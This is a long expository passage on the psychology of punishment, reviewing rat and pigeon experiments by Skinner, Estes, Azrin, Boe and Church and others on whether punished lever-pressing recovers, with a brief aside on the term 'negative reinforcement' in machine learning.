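# Does punishment eliminate operant behavior or only suppress it? The animal experiments and their counterparts in machine learning

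## What it means to suppress or to eliminate a response

In the psychology of learning, punishment is a procedure in which an animal's or person's behavior brings on an unpleasant event, such as an electric shock. The behavior often becomes less frequent during punishment, and psychologists have disagreed since the 1930s about why. One view is that punishment undoes the learning behind the behavior, much as reward built it up. The other is that the learning remains, and punishment reduces the behavior only until the shocks stop. Edward Thorndike, whose experiments with cats in puzzle boxes gave psychology its "law of effect", held both views in turn. *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) quotes him as saying in 1913 that annoying consequences weaken a response, and in 1932 that punishment weakened it "little or not at all".

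### The rat and the lever

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a hungry rat is put in a box with a lever and a food tray. The rat eventually presses the lever, a pellet drops into the tray, and from then on the rat presses more often.

The standard vocabulary owes much to B. F. Skinner's *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). A single lever press is a response. The whole class of acts that press the lever, whether with a paw or the nose, is an operant, so called because such behavior operates on the surroundings to produce consequences. No stimulus forces the rat to press the way a puff of air forces a blink. The rat presses more or less often, so experimenters measure the frequency of pressing, usually as a rate. The pellet is a reinforcer, and giving it after a press is reinforcement. Skinner counted an event as a reinforcer if the response becomes more frequent once the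 event is contingent (dependent) on it, whatever the event's physical nature and whether or not it gives pleasure.

When lever presses stop producing food pellets, pressing declines. Psychologists call both the procedure and the decline extinction. The decline can take many hours and can be uneven, because a pigeon whose pecks no longer produce food turns away, coos and flaps its wings, then comes back and tries again. Skinner treated the number of responses during extinction as a measure of the earlier conditioning, since an animal responds more after a long history of reward than after a few rewarded presses.

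An animal can also stop making a learned response while the learning remains intact. Skinner points out that a pigeon trained to stretch its neck for food does not stretch when it is full, but does so again when it is hungry. He also reports that pigeons still produced sizeable extinction curves after up to six years, about half a normal life span, without any chance to earn food by the trained response. So a response rate of zero under punishment is, by itself, little evidence that the response has been eliminated.

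Experimenters rarely give food for every press. On an interval schedule, the first press after a set time produces food, and earlier presses produce nothing. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a set number of presses, such as fifty. The time or number can be fixed or can vary around an average. On a fixed-interval schedule, responding slows after each pellet and then speeds up. On a variable-interval schedule, responding is very even. Skinner describes pigeons that pecked two or three times a second for as long as fifteen hours on a variable-interval schedule averaging five minutes, with no pause longer than fifteen or twenty seconds.

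Variable-interval schedules are useful for studying punishment because they produce a steady response rate, which makes even a modest drop easy to see. But food on these schedules becomes available with the passage of time, so a rat that presses half as often loses few pellets. On a ratio schedule, it would lose half its food. The same shock may therefore look more powerful on one schedule than on the other.

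If presses produce a reward only while a light is on, the rat comes to press mainly when the light is on. The light is a discriminative stimulus, a cue to whether a response will be rewarded.

### Two definitions of punishment

Now suppose that each press also brings a shock. Skinner wanted to define punishment "without presupposing any effect". He called a stimulus a positive reinforcer if presenting it after a response strengthens the response, and a negative reinforcer, or aversive stimulus, if removing it does. Punishment then means presenting a negative reinforcer after a response or removing a positive one, as in his examples of spanking a baby and taking its candy. Experiments must determine whether the response becomes less frequent afterwards.

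In a 1966 chapter, Nathan Azrin and William Holz defined punishment by its effect. The University of Idaho's lecture slides *Extinction and Punishment* give their definition as a consequence that lowers the future probability of the behavior that produced it. A shock that leaves pressing unchanged is therefore not punishment by their definition, though in Skinner's terms it is a punishment that did not work.

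Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto (2019), in *B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment*, connect Skinner's procedural definition with an asymmetrical view, in which punishment is only something the experimenter does and other processes explain any fall in responding. For instance, the rat might learn to do something else that avoids punishment. They connect Azrin and Holz's functional definition with a symmetrical view, in which punishment is a basic process and the mirror image of reinforcement.

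If punishment is defined as whatever reduces behavior, then "punishment reduces behavior" cannot be false, because a shock that fails to reduce behavior doesn't count as punishment. But this functional definition leaves open whether the reduction is permanent, since "future probability" doesn't specify how long it must last. A shock satisfies the definition whether it halves a rat's pressing for ten minutes or ends it for the rest of the rat's life. One can therefore accept Azrin and Holz's wording and still think that punishment never eliminates a response.

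Church considered defining punishment by suppression and found no logical objection, but the evidence on suppression varied so much that it seemed a poor basis for a definition. Escape, in which a response ends a shock that is already on, was far more dependable. He also noticed, however, that very few experimenters checked whether their shocks would teach escape. Azrin had punished pigeons with shocks lasting less than a tenth of a second, and Church doubted that a bird could learn to escape anything so brief. He settled for defining punishment by its procedure, in which a stimulus, mild or severe, depends on a response. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, kept closer to Skinner and defined a punishment as a noxious stimulus whose ending can teach escape or whose omission can teach avoidance, in which a response keeps the stimulus from coming on.

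Church distinguished punishment delivered while the response still earns food from punishment delivered during extinction, a distinction that matters for every experiment on recovery. In the first case, the rat is in conflict because the same press brings both a pellet and a shock. In the second, the rat has two reasons to stop, the shock and the absence of food, and a drop in pressing alone does not show which one caused it.

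### Four outcomes

Church and Solomon listed the same four results of punishing rewarded responses, in order of increasing strength. The weakest shocks produce only detection, meaning that the animal can use the shock as a cue but does not respond less. Stronger shocks suppress the response temporarily, and it recovers completely. Still stronger shocks produce partial suppression, from which the response never fully recovers. With the strongest shocks, the response stops and does not return. Solomon gave the range as roughly 0.1 to 4 milliamperes for rats, cats and dogs, and held that, other things being equal, varying the intensity alone can produce any of the four results. He thought that psychologists who called the effects of punishment typically temporary or typically permanent were oversimplifying "irresponsibly".

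Church describes the top of the scale as complete suppression "without recovery", while Solomon describes it as "no observable recovery". Solomon's wording is better because an experimenter watches an animal only for a certain number of days under certain conditions. If the response has not fully recovered by the end, the result is lasting suppression. Elimination is a stronger claim. It means that the learning that would allow the response to return is gone, so the response would not return under any condition, including those that nobody tried.

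"Recovery" is also ambiguous, because responding can return while punishment continues or after it stops. The dispute is mainly about the second case. Azrin found that pigeons given brief, moderate shocks immediately pecked less, but adapted and returned to their old rate over a number of sessions while the shocks continued. Church notes that after mild punishment ended, responding could temporarily rise above the level expected without any punishment. A high rate just after the last shock therefore does not reliably measure the strength of the old learning.

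### Four tests of what remains

When a rat has nearly stopped pressing a lever under punishment, an experimenter can test in several ways how much of the original learning remains. In any of these tests, a return of pressing shows that the learning survived, provided the experimenter can rule out that the rat learned the response afresh, but if pressing does not return, the learning may be gone or the test may have been the wrong one.

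The experimenter can turn off the shock and leave the food off as well. By Skinner's arithmetic, if one punishment subtracted what one reinforcement adds, a rat with fifty rewarded presses followed by twenty-five punished ones should have the same extinction curve as a rat with only twenty-five rewarded presses. If the punished rat eventually makes as many presses as an unpunished rat with fifty rewarded presses, the punishment subtracted nothing. Because no food arrives during the test, nothing retrains the rat, and any pressing that returns must come from the old learning.

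A shortfall is harder to interpret. The rat might have made some of the missing presses if the experimenter had waited longer, or if it had been less afraid of the lever. The result can also depend on the measure. Church cites a case in which punishment reduced the number of responses made before extinction was complete but did not shorten the time extinction took. Recovery can also be misread. If shocks came only when food was unavailable, the shock may have become a discriminative stimulus for "no food", and ending the shocks removes the sign that pressing is useless. Azrin and Holz suggested this reading of a classic result from 1944, and Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) revisited it in experiments with rats. On this reading, the return of pressing still shows that the rat's learning about food survived, but not that punishment itself has only a temporary effect.

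Turning off the shock while food remains available is closer to what people want to know in practice, but the results are harder to interpret. Once a press earns a pellet, the rat is being trained again, so only the presses before the first pellet reflect the old learning alone. If the rat doesn't resume pressing, the result is no clearer. A rat that avoids the lever never finds out that the shock is off, so it would behave the same way whether its old learning was gone or was intact but suppressed by fear.

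A third test is to change the setting. The rat learns to press in one box, is punished in a box that looks and smells different, and then returns to the original box. If pressing resumes there, psychologists call this renewal. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* treats renewal as a sign that punishment adds new learning, tied to its setting, which controls whether the rat acts on the original learning. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, a 2026 review, likewise describes punishment as creating a competing association between the response and its unpleasant outcome. When the test takes place without food, renewal is strong evidence against elimination, since a change of box cannot teach a rat to press. The experimenter needs a comparison group that stays in the punishment box with the shock off; otherwise the end of punishment might explain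 the return of pressing as well as the move does. The absence of renewal proves little, because the rat may also be afraid in the original box.

Responses also return in this way after extinction. Skinner called extinction an effective way of "removing an operant from the repertoire" and doubted that punishment was effective, but extinction does not remove the operant either if renewal is the test. Evidence that a punished response survives therefore does not show that extinction would have worked better.

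Finally, the experimenter can reward pressing again and compare how fast the punished rats relearn it with how fast rats that never learned to press pick it up. If the punished rats are faster, some of the original learning survived, even if the response had failed to appear in every other test. The comparison rats need the same experience of the box and the food tray, because otherwise the punished rats may be faster only because they know where the pellets drop. If both groups learn at the same speed, that is about the best evidence of elimination this kind of test can give, though leftover fear could be slowing the punished rats as much as old learning speeds them up. If the punished rats are slower, punishment had a lasting effect, but the test doesn't show whether they kept what they had learned about pressing for food.

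### The two meanings of "negative reinforcement"

In modern psychology, negative reinforcement strengthens behavior. If pressing a lever turns off a shock and the rat comes to press more, the end of the shock has negatively reinforced pressing. If pressing turns the shock on instead, the procedure is punishment. Many people use "negative reinforcement" to mean punishment, as Skinner did in the 1930s.

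Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto trace how Skinner changed his mind. In 1935 he classed stimuli as positive or negative according to whether they raised or lowered the strength of a response. He called the lowering "negative conditioning" and treated it as the mirror image of reward. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938) he also used "negative reinforcement" for this, but he now wrote that the result was "possibly" a decrease. He had become more cautious because he had since developed the idea of a reserve, a stock of potential responses that reinforcement fills and extinction drains. Punishment might shrink the stock, or it might leave the stock intact and slow the rate at which responses come out of it, in which case Skinner thought it should not be called negative conditioning. His experiments with a lever that slapped the rat persuaded him that the stock was untouched and that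 an emotional state was holding the responses back.

By 1953 Skinner defined a negative reinforcer as something that strengthens behavior when it is taken away, and he kept that definition when he looked back in *The Behavior of Organisms at Fifty*, a chapter of *Recent Issues*. In his 1979 autobiography he admitted that he had first used the term "incorrectly, to mean 'punishment'". To reinforce is to strengthen, so a reinforcement that weakens behavior is a contradiction in terms. In 1975 Jack Michael proposed that psychologists give up the distinction between positive and negative reinforcement altogether, a suggestion that still puzzled Sidman (2006) in *The Distinction Between Positive and Negative Reinforcement*. Some machine-learning papers still use "negative reinforcement" in the older sense, to mean penalizing an output.

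## The early experiments in which punished responses recovered

### Thorndike and the word "wrong"

Thorndike wrote in 1913 that annoying consequences weaken a response. Church quotes his definition of an annoying state of affairs as one that the animal "does nothing to preserve" and often acts to end. This definition includes more than painful consequences. A shock fits it, and arguably so does hearing that one has made a mistake.

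Most of the experiments that changed Thorndike's mind used relatively mild punishers. In a typical task, a person saw an unfamiliar foreign word beside five English words and guessed which one was the translation. The experimenter said "right" or "wrong", and the same word appeared again later. People tended to repeat guesses that had been called "right". If "wrong" had the opposite effect, they should have avoided the guesses it followed, but they still made many of them. By 1932 such results had turned Thorndike against his earlier view, and he then dropped the half of the law of effect under which punishment weakens behavior and kept the half about reward (Almeida, 2017, *A perspectiva assimétrica sobre punição segundo William K. Estes e Murray Sidman*).

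Thorndike still thought that punishment could change behavior indirectly. In a 1931 passage quoted by Solomon, he wrote that an annoyer might show the learner that a response brings distress, make him fear an object, or make him jump back from a place. On this view, a child who has burned her hand stays away from the stove because it now frightens her, even though her tendency to reach for it is as strong as before.

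The word-guessing results are weak support for so general a conclusion. Hearing "wrong" is a very mild punishment, and with five choices it leaves the learner four other words to pick from. Choosing a word may also make a person more likely to choose it again, so "wrong" could weaken the choice but only enough to cancel this tendency. Testing this would require comparing guesses that were called "wrong" with guesses that drew no comment.

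William Estes, who ran the most influential of the early shock experiments, objected mainly to the mildness of the punishers used in earlier studies. In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, Estes (1967) wrote that the evidence behind Thorndike's revisions came almost entirely from punishers that caused little or no pain, usually just an indication that a response was incorrect. He made the same complaint about Skinner's study, the only one on punished lever pressing published before 1940.

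### Skinner's reserve

Skinner's study arose from a problem in measuring the effect of rewards. While presses still produce food, a rat's rate of pressing rises to a maximum and stays there. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto describe how Skinner noticed in 1933 that rewards given after that point still have an effect, because the rat makes more presses once the food stops. Two rats that press equally fast while food is available can therefore differ in how long they keep pressing once it stops.

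In 1936 Skinner, who measured learning by how persistently an animal responded without food, described reinforcement as creating a number of potential responses that the animal could later make without further reward. In his account, each unrewarded response reduced that number by one. He called the number of responses that one reward adds the extinction ratio.

By 1938 Skinner called this stock of potential responses the "reserve". Almeida quotes his definition of it as "a hypothetical entity", meaning a convenient way to summarize results rather than something to look for in the brain. The rat's rate of pressing at any moment is proportional to what is left in the reserve. A fall in the rate can therefore mean either that the reserve is smaller or that the rat is using it more slowly. Skinner held that hunger and emotion affect only how fast the rat uses it.

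To apply this to punishment, suppose that each of 32 rewarded presses adds ten potential presses to a rat's reserve, for a total of 320 (the numbers are invented). The food then stops for good, and an unpunished rat uses half of its remaining reserve each hour. Two other rats with the same training are punished during the first hour only. In one, punishment leaves the reserve intact but lowers the share the rat uses in that hour from a half to a tenth. In the other, punishment destroys 256 potential presses at the start of the hour, and the rat still uses half of what remains.

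| Presses in extinction | No punishment | Punishment slows the use of the reserve | Punishment shrinks the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 (punishment) | 160 | 32 | 32 |
| Hour 2 | 80 | 144 | 16 |
| Hour 3 | 40 | 72 | 8 |
| Hour 4 | 20 | 36 | 4 |
| Hour 5 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Total after five hours | 310 | 302 | 62 |
| Eventual total | 320 | 320 | 64 |

The two punished rats are indistinguishable in the first hour, when both press 32 times. The rat that was only slowed down still has 288 potential presses, and it makes 144 of them in the second hour, compared with the unpunished rat's 80. It has to press faster than the unpunished rat at some point because it has presses to make up. The rat with the smaller reserve continues to slow down and ends with a fifth of the unpunished rat's total.

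There are also intermediate cases, in which a punished rat's rate returns to the unpunished rat's rate and then declines with it, without ever exceeding it. The rat's pressing has recovered in the ordinary sense, but it never makes up the presses it missed during punishment, so by Skinner's accounting it has lost part of its reserve.

### The lever that slapped

In *The Behavior of Organisms*, Skinner (1938) recorded a rat's responses with a pen that drew a line across a sheet of paper and moved up one step with each response. The height of the line showed the number of responses so far, and its slope showed the rate.

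Skinner punished rats with a lever that sprang back and slapped their paws when they pressed it. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto count five experiments of this kind. In all five, the rats had first earned food on an intermittent schedule, most likely for the first press after every four minutes. Four of the experiments tested the slap in extinction, when pressing no longer produced food, and the fifth alternated slaps with food.

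The slapped rats pressed less at first. According to Solomon's summary, their rate later rose above the usual rate in extinction, and the total number of presses before they stopped was no lower than without slaps. The middle column of the table shows this pattern. Skinner took it as evidence that the slap had not affected the reserve.

Skinner then had to explain why the rats had slowed down. In his system, either reduced hunger or emotion could slow pressing, but he held that a rat does not make up for presses it missed because its drive was low. The slapped rats did make up for theirs, so he settled on emotion. He proposed that the slap produced an emotional state, and that the lever and the first movements of pressing it came to produce the same state because they had been paired with the slap. A rat that approached the lever would become upset and stop, with all its presses still in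 reserve. He thought this was obviously related to what Freud called repression.

Skinner took part of this explanation from Konorski and Miller, who in 1937 had objected to his earlier assumption that punishment simply lowers the strength of a response. They proposed that the sensations of making the response come to signal the unpleasant event, and that the animal then makes another response incompatible with the punished one. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto point out that Skinner adopted the idea of a signal but left out the incompatible response.

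The matching totals are good evidence that a slap on the paw does not erase what a rat has learned about pressing, but they are much weaker evidence about punishment in general. The slap was mild, and in some of the experiments the rats got used to it. The conclusion also depends on finding no difference between slapped and unslapped rats, and the variation from one rat to the next could easily obscure a modest loss. In a 1966 preface, Skinner wrote that most of the book's records now looked "quite crude", and he noted that experiments might last for weeks instead of the hour that was standard in the 1930s.

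### Estes turns to electric shock

Estes did his punishment experiments with Skinner as his adviser and published them in 1944. He disliked Thorndike's final, lopsided law of effect. He recalled finding it hard to see why evolution would have produced one mechanism for learning from good consequences and a quite different one for learning from bad ones. Thorndike and Skinner had both used mild punishers, so he wanted to know whether a severe one would have effects as large and regular as those of reward.

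When rats received an electric shock immediately after pressing a lever, all of them pressed less, and stronger shocks or a longer period of punishment suppressed pressing more and for longer. At first, these results led Estes to think that punishment might after all be the simple opposite of reward and weaken a response directly, but the way pressing recovered did not fit this view.

His Experiment F shows the problem. After the rats had learned to press, two groups that would later be shocked were trained with food available every four minutes, one group for an hour and the other for five hours. A third group, which would receive no shocks, had one hour of the same training. The food then stopped for all three groups. For the first forty minutes without food, every press by the rats in the first two groups brought a shock. On each of the next four days, all the rats spent an hour in the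 box with neither food nor shock.

The unpunished rats pressed less each session, as rats normally do in extinction. The punished rats pressed very little while the shocks lasted, but more in the sessions that followed. Those with one hour of training returned to the level of the unpunished rats, and those with five hours rose above it. Estes called a rise above the unpunished level "compensatory recovery".

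He reasoned that if shocks only sped up extinction, the punished rats should have kept pressing less and less after the shocks stopped, and they certainly should never have overtaken rats that had received no shocks. The first half of this argument is sound, because presses that return without any food must come from the original learning.

The second half is weaker because the unpunished rats had only one hour of training, while the punished rats that overtook them had five. Rats with five hours of intermittent reward would probably have pressed more in extinction even without shocks, so their higher rate does not show that they were making up for lost presses. The punished rats with one hour of training can be fairly compared with the unpunished rats, and their rate only rose to match. If it never went higher, they did not make up the presses they had missed, and the experiment does not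 repeat Skinner's finding of equal totals. The experiment is evidence that much of the learning survived the shocks, but it does not show whether all of it did.

The same experiment suggested that lever pressing is harder to suppress in rats with more training. Estes later noted that some studies did not find this when every press earned food during training, but he knew of no contrary results for intermittent reward.

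### From recovery to fear

Estes considered two simple explanations for the recovery. One was that the shock had been absent while the rats were learning to press, so turning it off made the box more like the place where pressing had been rewarded. The other was that the rats were responding to an improvement, since a press that brings nothing is better than a press that brings a shock. Estes rejected both. A stronger shock is a bigger change from training, and its removal is a bigger improvement, so either explanation implies relatively more recovery after severe punishment, but his rats had shown relatively less.

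A better idea came from an experiment that Estes and Skinner published in 1941. They gave rats shocks regardless of what the rats did, with a signal before each shock. The signal soon disrupted whatever the rats were doing to get food. Psychologists call this a conditioned emotional response, or conditioned fear.

The same thing could happen in punishment without any separate signal. Just before each shock, the rat sees the lever, walks up to it and feels it move. If these sights and sensations come to arouse fear as the signal did, the rat will become afraid the next time it approaches the lever and stop before completing a press. Church quotes the 1944 version of the idea, in which any stimulus present during a "disturbing or traumatic stimulus" can later arouse the same emotional state by itself. This is close to Skinner's account of the slap, but Estes found ways to test it.

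If fear of the box suppresses pressing, shocks should suppress it even when they do not depend on pressing. Estes found broadly similar suppression and recovery with such shocks. Removing the fear should also speed up recovery. A rat gradually stops fearing a signal that keeps appearing without a shock, so a rat that spends time in the box without being shocked should press more afterwards, even if it could not press during that time.

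In Experiment J, Estes tested whether time in the box without the lever affected recovery from punishment. Rats first learned to press the lever for food that was available every four minutes. Estes then stopped the food and punished every press with shock for ten minutes. Afterwards, one group spent two one-hour periods in the boxes with the levers removed, while the other group stayed out of the boxes. Both groups then had six hourly sessions with the lever back in place and no food or shock. Estes reported that recovery was "very greatly accelerated" in the group that had spent time in the boxes.

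This is a stronger experiment than Experiment F because the rats could not relearn pressing during the two hours in the box, where they had no lever and could earn no food. The time there must have removed something that was keeping them from using what they had already learned. If the shocks had erased that learning, sitting in an empty box should not have brought it back.

It is less certain that fear was what faded. A rat might also have learned to back away from the part of the box where the lever was, and it could have unlearned this habit during the same two hours. Estes claimed only that fear accounted for "at least a major portion" of the normal effect of punishment. He also did not expect two hours without a lever to remove all the fear. The rats could sniff around the place where the lever had been, but they could not see it or feel it move, so any fear tied to those sensations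 had no chance to fade.

Fear of a punished act fades when the animal performs the act, or comes close to it, and nothing bad happens. An animal too frightened to come close never has this experience. Conditioned fear can therefore explain why a response recovers quickly after mild punishment, and gives some reason to expect a slower recovery after severe punishment.

The theory also lacked a detailed explanation of why a frightened rat stops pressing a lever, a gap that Estes was slow to acknowledge. In 1967 he conceded that most researchers had been content to observe that the animal "freezes", which describes the behavior without explaining it.

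### A few experiments become a general rule

In 1948, four years after Estes's monograph, Skinner published *Walden Two*, a novel about a utopian community that does without punishment. Its spokesman, Frazier, says that "in the long run punishment doesn't reduce the probability that an act will occur". In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner himself wrote that punishment "does not permanently reduce a tendency to respond", and again compared the result to Freud's repressed wishes. He also argued that punishment has harmful emotional side effects and that people use it because it works quickly. A teacher who threatens a noisy class gets silence at once, whereas the benefits of rewarding good work come later. Shahan and colleagues trace the view that punishment has only indirect and temporary effects partly to Estes's recovery result.

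Frazier's sentence goes well beyond the slap experiments. Skinner had found that a mild punisher, applied while food was withheld, did not lower the total number of presses a rat went on to make. Frazier's sentence omits both conditions. The withholding of food makes the result particularly hard to apply in practice. During extinction, a rat eventually stops pressing whether or not it is punished, so the experiment can only test whether punishment makes it stop sooner. But people usually punish behavior that is still rewarded, as when a child steals sweets and gets to eat them, and the experiment does not reveal much about such cases.

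Solomon attacked the general rule in a 1963 address to the Eastern Psychological Association, which he published the following year. He called the rule a "legend", traced it to Thorndike and described the scientific basis for Skinner's conclusions as "shabby". Skinner had held that the effects of reward were more powerful and lasting than the weak effects of punishment, but Solomon saw no conclusive evidence that they were. He suspected that psychologists had been too willing to believe this out of kindness. He also thought that the legend might have discouraged people from studying punishment between 1930 and 1955, which would have made contrary results less likely to emerge.

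Some contrary results were already in print when Skinner wrote. Solomon cited a 1927 study by Warden and Aylesworth in which rats had to learn which of two visual stimuli led to food. They learned faster and more reliably if wrong choices brought a shock than if wrong choices only went unrewarded. Church describes a similar experiment that Muenzinger published in 1934, in which rats chose between a black card and a white card. Over 100 trials, rats that received weak shocks for wrong choices averaged 10.8 errors, compared with 30.0 for rats that received no shocks.

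These experiments refute the idea that punishment has no useful effect on learning. They are weaker evidence against the claim that its effect is temporary, because the shocks continued while the rats were learning and the rats always had a rewarded choice. To show that the effect lasts, an experimenter has to stop the shocks and wait to see whether the punished behavior returns.

Solomon also objected that Thorndike had no way to tell whether a punished response became rarer because the habit had weakened or because a competing response had displaced it. The objection is fair, but it applies just as much to anyone who claims that a habit is gone. Solomon accepted something like this at the end of his address, when he admitted that he had overstated some of his conclusions and described Skinner's position as "if correct at all, only conditionally correct".

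Solomon's summary of the 1944 monograph covers only half of Estes's findings. He wrote that Estes had obtained results similar to Skinner's and had attributed them to an anxiety that "dissipated rapidly". This fairly describes what happened after brief punishment, such as the forty minutes of Experiment F or the ten minutes of Experiment J. But Estes had also seen cases in which prolonged severe punishment could evidently delay recovery "indefinitely".

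He regarded these cases as the main difficulty for his theory, since fear ought to fade once the shocks stop. To explain them, he added the idea of learned withdrawal: a rat punished severely for long enough might learn to back away whenever it saw the lever, which would prevent it from pressing. By 1967 he considered this the weakest part of his account, partly because nobody had directly observed such a habit replacing the punished response.

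## Intense punishment and lasting suppression

Estes's own results suggested that the strength of the shock mattered. Church reports that a short period of mild shock during extinction did not change how many times Estes's rats pressed the lever or how long they took to stop. Ten minutes of severe shock reduced the number of presses but not the time, and an hour of it reduced both. But Silva (2019) points out in *Efeitos Permanentes versus Temporários da Punição* that Estes did not specify the intensity of his mild shock. From the late 1950s, other researchers measured the intensity and varied it systematically.

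### How much shock stops an animal

In a 1962 experiment that Church treats as representative, Karsh trained rats to run down an eight-foot alley to food. After 75 trials, each rat had one trial a day for forty days, with a shock lasting a tenth of a second accompanying the food. Different groups received 0, 75, 150, 300 or 600 volts. A 250,000-ohm resistor in the circuit limited the current through the rat to 1.2 milliamperes at 300 volts.

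Rats that received 75 volts ran about as fast as rats that received no shock. Those that received 150 volts slowed down but kept running. At 300 and 600 volts, the rats stopped running within a few trials. Karsh found that punishment had more effect on rats that had made more rewarded runs. Estes had found the opposite with lever pressing, perhaps because his rats had earned food only occasionally.

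Both the food and the shock were present at the end of the alley throughout, so a rat that refused to run on the fortieth day was still avoiding a real shock. The experiment measures how strong a shock must be to keep a rat away from food. It provides no evidence about whether running would have returned once the shock stopped.

In *Punishment and recovery during fixed-ratio performance* (1959) and several later studies, Azrin punished pigeons for pecking a key that still produced food. According to Church, every peck brought a shock, usually for less than a tenth of a second, through electrodes implanted in the bird's back. Shocks of 10 volts had no apparent effect. At 80 volts the birds pecked less but did not stop, and at 130 volts, with slightly longer shocks, they stopped completely. The voltages are not comparable with Karsh's because the shocks were delivered differently, but both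 experimenters found that punishment could have no effect, slow the animal's responding or stop it, depending on the intensity.

Azrin also ran sessions without shock, so his experiments are relevant to recovery. But birds that had adapted to moderate shocks were already pecking at their old rate, so they had no suppression left to recover from. They were also still pecking when the shocks stopped, so they had ample opportunity to notice the change.

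### Full strength at once or by degrees

Azrin tested each bird at many intensities, sometimes in ascending order, whereas Karsh tested each rat at only one. The difference matters because a strong shock suppresses responding less in an animal that has already had weaker ones.

In 1960, Miller studied rats that ran down an alley for food. One group had 150 trials with food alone and then received a 335-volt shock when they picked up the food. Another group began receiving shocks halfway through the 150 trials, and these shocks gradually became stronger. When they reached 335 volts, they affected this group much less than the first.

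Church notes that earlier shocks in a different apparatus did not protect the rats. This suggests that the protection was not just reduced sensitivity to shock, which should not depend on where the rats received the earlier shocks. Kamin obtained a similar result with conditioned fear. But Baron and Antonitis found that 18 trials of shock in one apparatus made mice more resistant to punishment in another, so some resistance may carry over between settings.

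A more likely explanation of Miller's result is that the rats kept running as the shocks grew stronger. A weak shock does not stop a rat from reaching the food and eating it, and neither does the next shock, which is only slightly stronger. By the time the shock reaches 335 volts, the rat has made dozens of runs on which it got both shock and food, and it has learned to keep going in that alley despite the shock. A rat whose first shock is 335 volts may stop running after a few trials, before it can learn this.

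Church concludes that experiments that present shocks in ascending order of intensity tend to understate the effect of strong shocks. Solomon points out that a punisher works better if it is intense from the start. A parent who begins with a quiet word and works up to shouting over several weeks is using something like Miller's gradual procedure, and may find that shouting hardly affects the child.

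### An animal that stops cannot learn that the shock is off

If an experimenter disconnects the shock, a pigeon that still pecks once a minute will find out within about a minute, but a rat that has stopped pressing altogether will not learn that the shock is gone or whether a press would now earn food.

Very strong punishment can therefore suppress behavior for a long time because the animal stops responding and gets no evidence that the punishment has ended. This has little to do with how much learning the punishment destroyed. Moderate shock leaves some responding, and each unpunished response gives the animal evidence that conditions have changed. A small increase in intensity can make suppression last much longer if it is enough to reduce a low rate of responding to zero.

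Storms, Boroczi and Broen reported such a case in *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962). Rats deprived of food for 23 hours pressed a bar to get it. Punishment stopped the pressing, which did not return for two weeks. When the experimenters then extended the deprivation to 47 and 71 hours, one of the four rats began pressing again.

That rat must have kept at least some of what it had learned, because greater hunger gives a rat a stronger reason to press a bar but does not teach it that pressing produces food. The other three rats may have lost what they had learned, or they may have been too frightened to act on it even after three days without food. Two weeks is a long follow-up for these experiments, but a rat that never presses during that time does not find out whether pressing is safe.

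The breed may also have contributed. Solomon cites a later study in which the same three researchers found albino rats more resistant to punishment than hooded ones, so four hooded rats are not a good guide to rats in general.

Appel published a study of punishment in squirrel monkeys in 1961 and reported work on punishment intensity in 1963. Solomon cited the 1963 work along with new articles by Karsh and by Walters and Rogers, and concluded from them that high shock intensities produce "lasting suppression effects".

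Solomon thought that when an animal has no other way to get food, its hunger and the intensity of the punisher are the main predictors of whether the punished behavior recovers. In most experiments where suppression proved temporary, the animal had to "take a chance or go hungry". A very hungry animal is more likely to take the chance, and if the shock is off, one attempt can be enough to start the behavior's recovery.

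Church also describes a case with a much longer follow-up, which Boardman published in 1962. A five-year-old boy stole, set fires and ran away from school, and a therapist told his parents to punish such behavior immediately and severely. They spanked him, refused him meals and locked him out of the house. The main symptoms disappeared within a week and did not recur in the next eleven months. Miller predicted that the effect would be temporary, and suggested that the boy might have improved because he was getting more attention from his parents. This is one child with no comparison case, and he presumably still lived with parents who were ready to punish him again, so the case does not show how he would have behaved without that threat.

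### Fifteen minutes of shock and nine hours of extinction

Boe and Church tested recovery more directly in 1967. According to Silva, they gave sixty rats three sessions in which the first press after each four-minute interval earned food, then nine one-hour sessions without food. From the fifth to the twentieth minute of the first of these nine sessions, five of the six groups received shocks for pressing, each group at a different voltage, which was 35, 50, 75, 120 or 220 volts (about 0.23, 0.33, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.47 milliamperes). The experimenters then stopped the shocks permanently and kept counting presses for the remaining eight hours and forty minutes.

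The stronger the shock, the less the rats pressed while it was on and the less they recovered afterwards. Boe and Church added up each rat's presses over the nine sessions and expressed the total as a percentage of its presses in the last session with food. The groups still differed at the end, and the percentages were lowest for the rats that had received 120 or 220 volts.

The permanent shortfall contradicts Skinner's idea of a reserve of potential presses, because rats with an intact reserve should eventually have made up the presses they missed. Either the shock removed presses from the reserve, which Skinner said it did not do, or there is no such reserve. His account could still be correct if the rats were too frightened to press even after nearly nine hours without shock, but he had expected the emotional effects to fade.

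Boe and Church thought that Skinner and Estes had found full recovery because their punishers were mild and imprecise. The force of Skinner's slap, for instance, depended on how hard the rat pressed the lever. Silva adds that Estes's shock was probably weaker than 35 volts, judging by how little it suppressed pressing. That inference is somewhat circular, since it estimates the shock's strength from the effect that the strength is supposed to explain. The comparison among Boe and Church's groups is better evidence, because they set the voltages in advance.

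Figueira repeated Skinner's experiment in 2015 with twenty rats and a shock of 1.0 milliampere in place of the slap. Silva reports that in the first ten minutes of extinction, while presses brought shocks, the punished rats averaged 5 presses and the unpunished rats 38. By the end of the experiment, after two sessions of two hours each, the averages had reached 54 and 257. After the shocks stopped, then, the punished rats pressed about 49 times and the others about 219. If the shock had only delayed their presses, the punished rats should have made more than 219 in that period. Instead they fell further behind, although 49 presses without a shock would seem enough to learn that the shocks had stopped. In a second experiment with thirty rats and five hours of extinction, Figueira again found no recovery in the punished group.

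Silva's replication used nine rats in three groups and followed Boe and Church's procedure. During the fifteen minutes of punishment, the rats could receive a shock at most once every thirty seconds, so none received more than about thirty shocks.

| Silva's rats in extinction | No shock | 0.5 mA | 1.0 mA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average presses in the first hour | 140 | 25 | 46 |
| Average presses in all nine hours | 302 | 130 | 129 |
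| Median total, as a percentage of presses in the last session with food | 70% | 59% | 12% |

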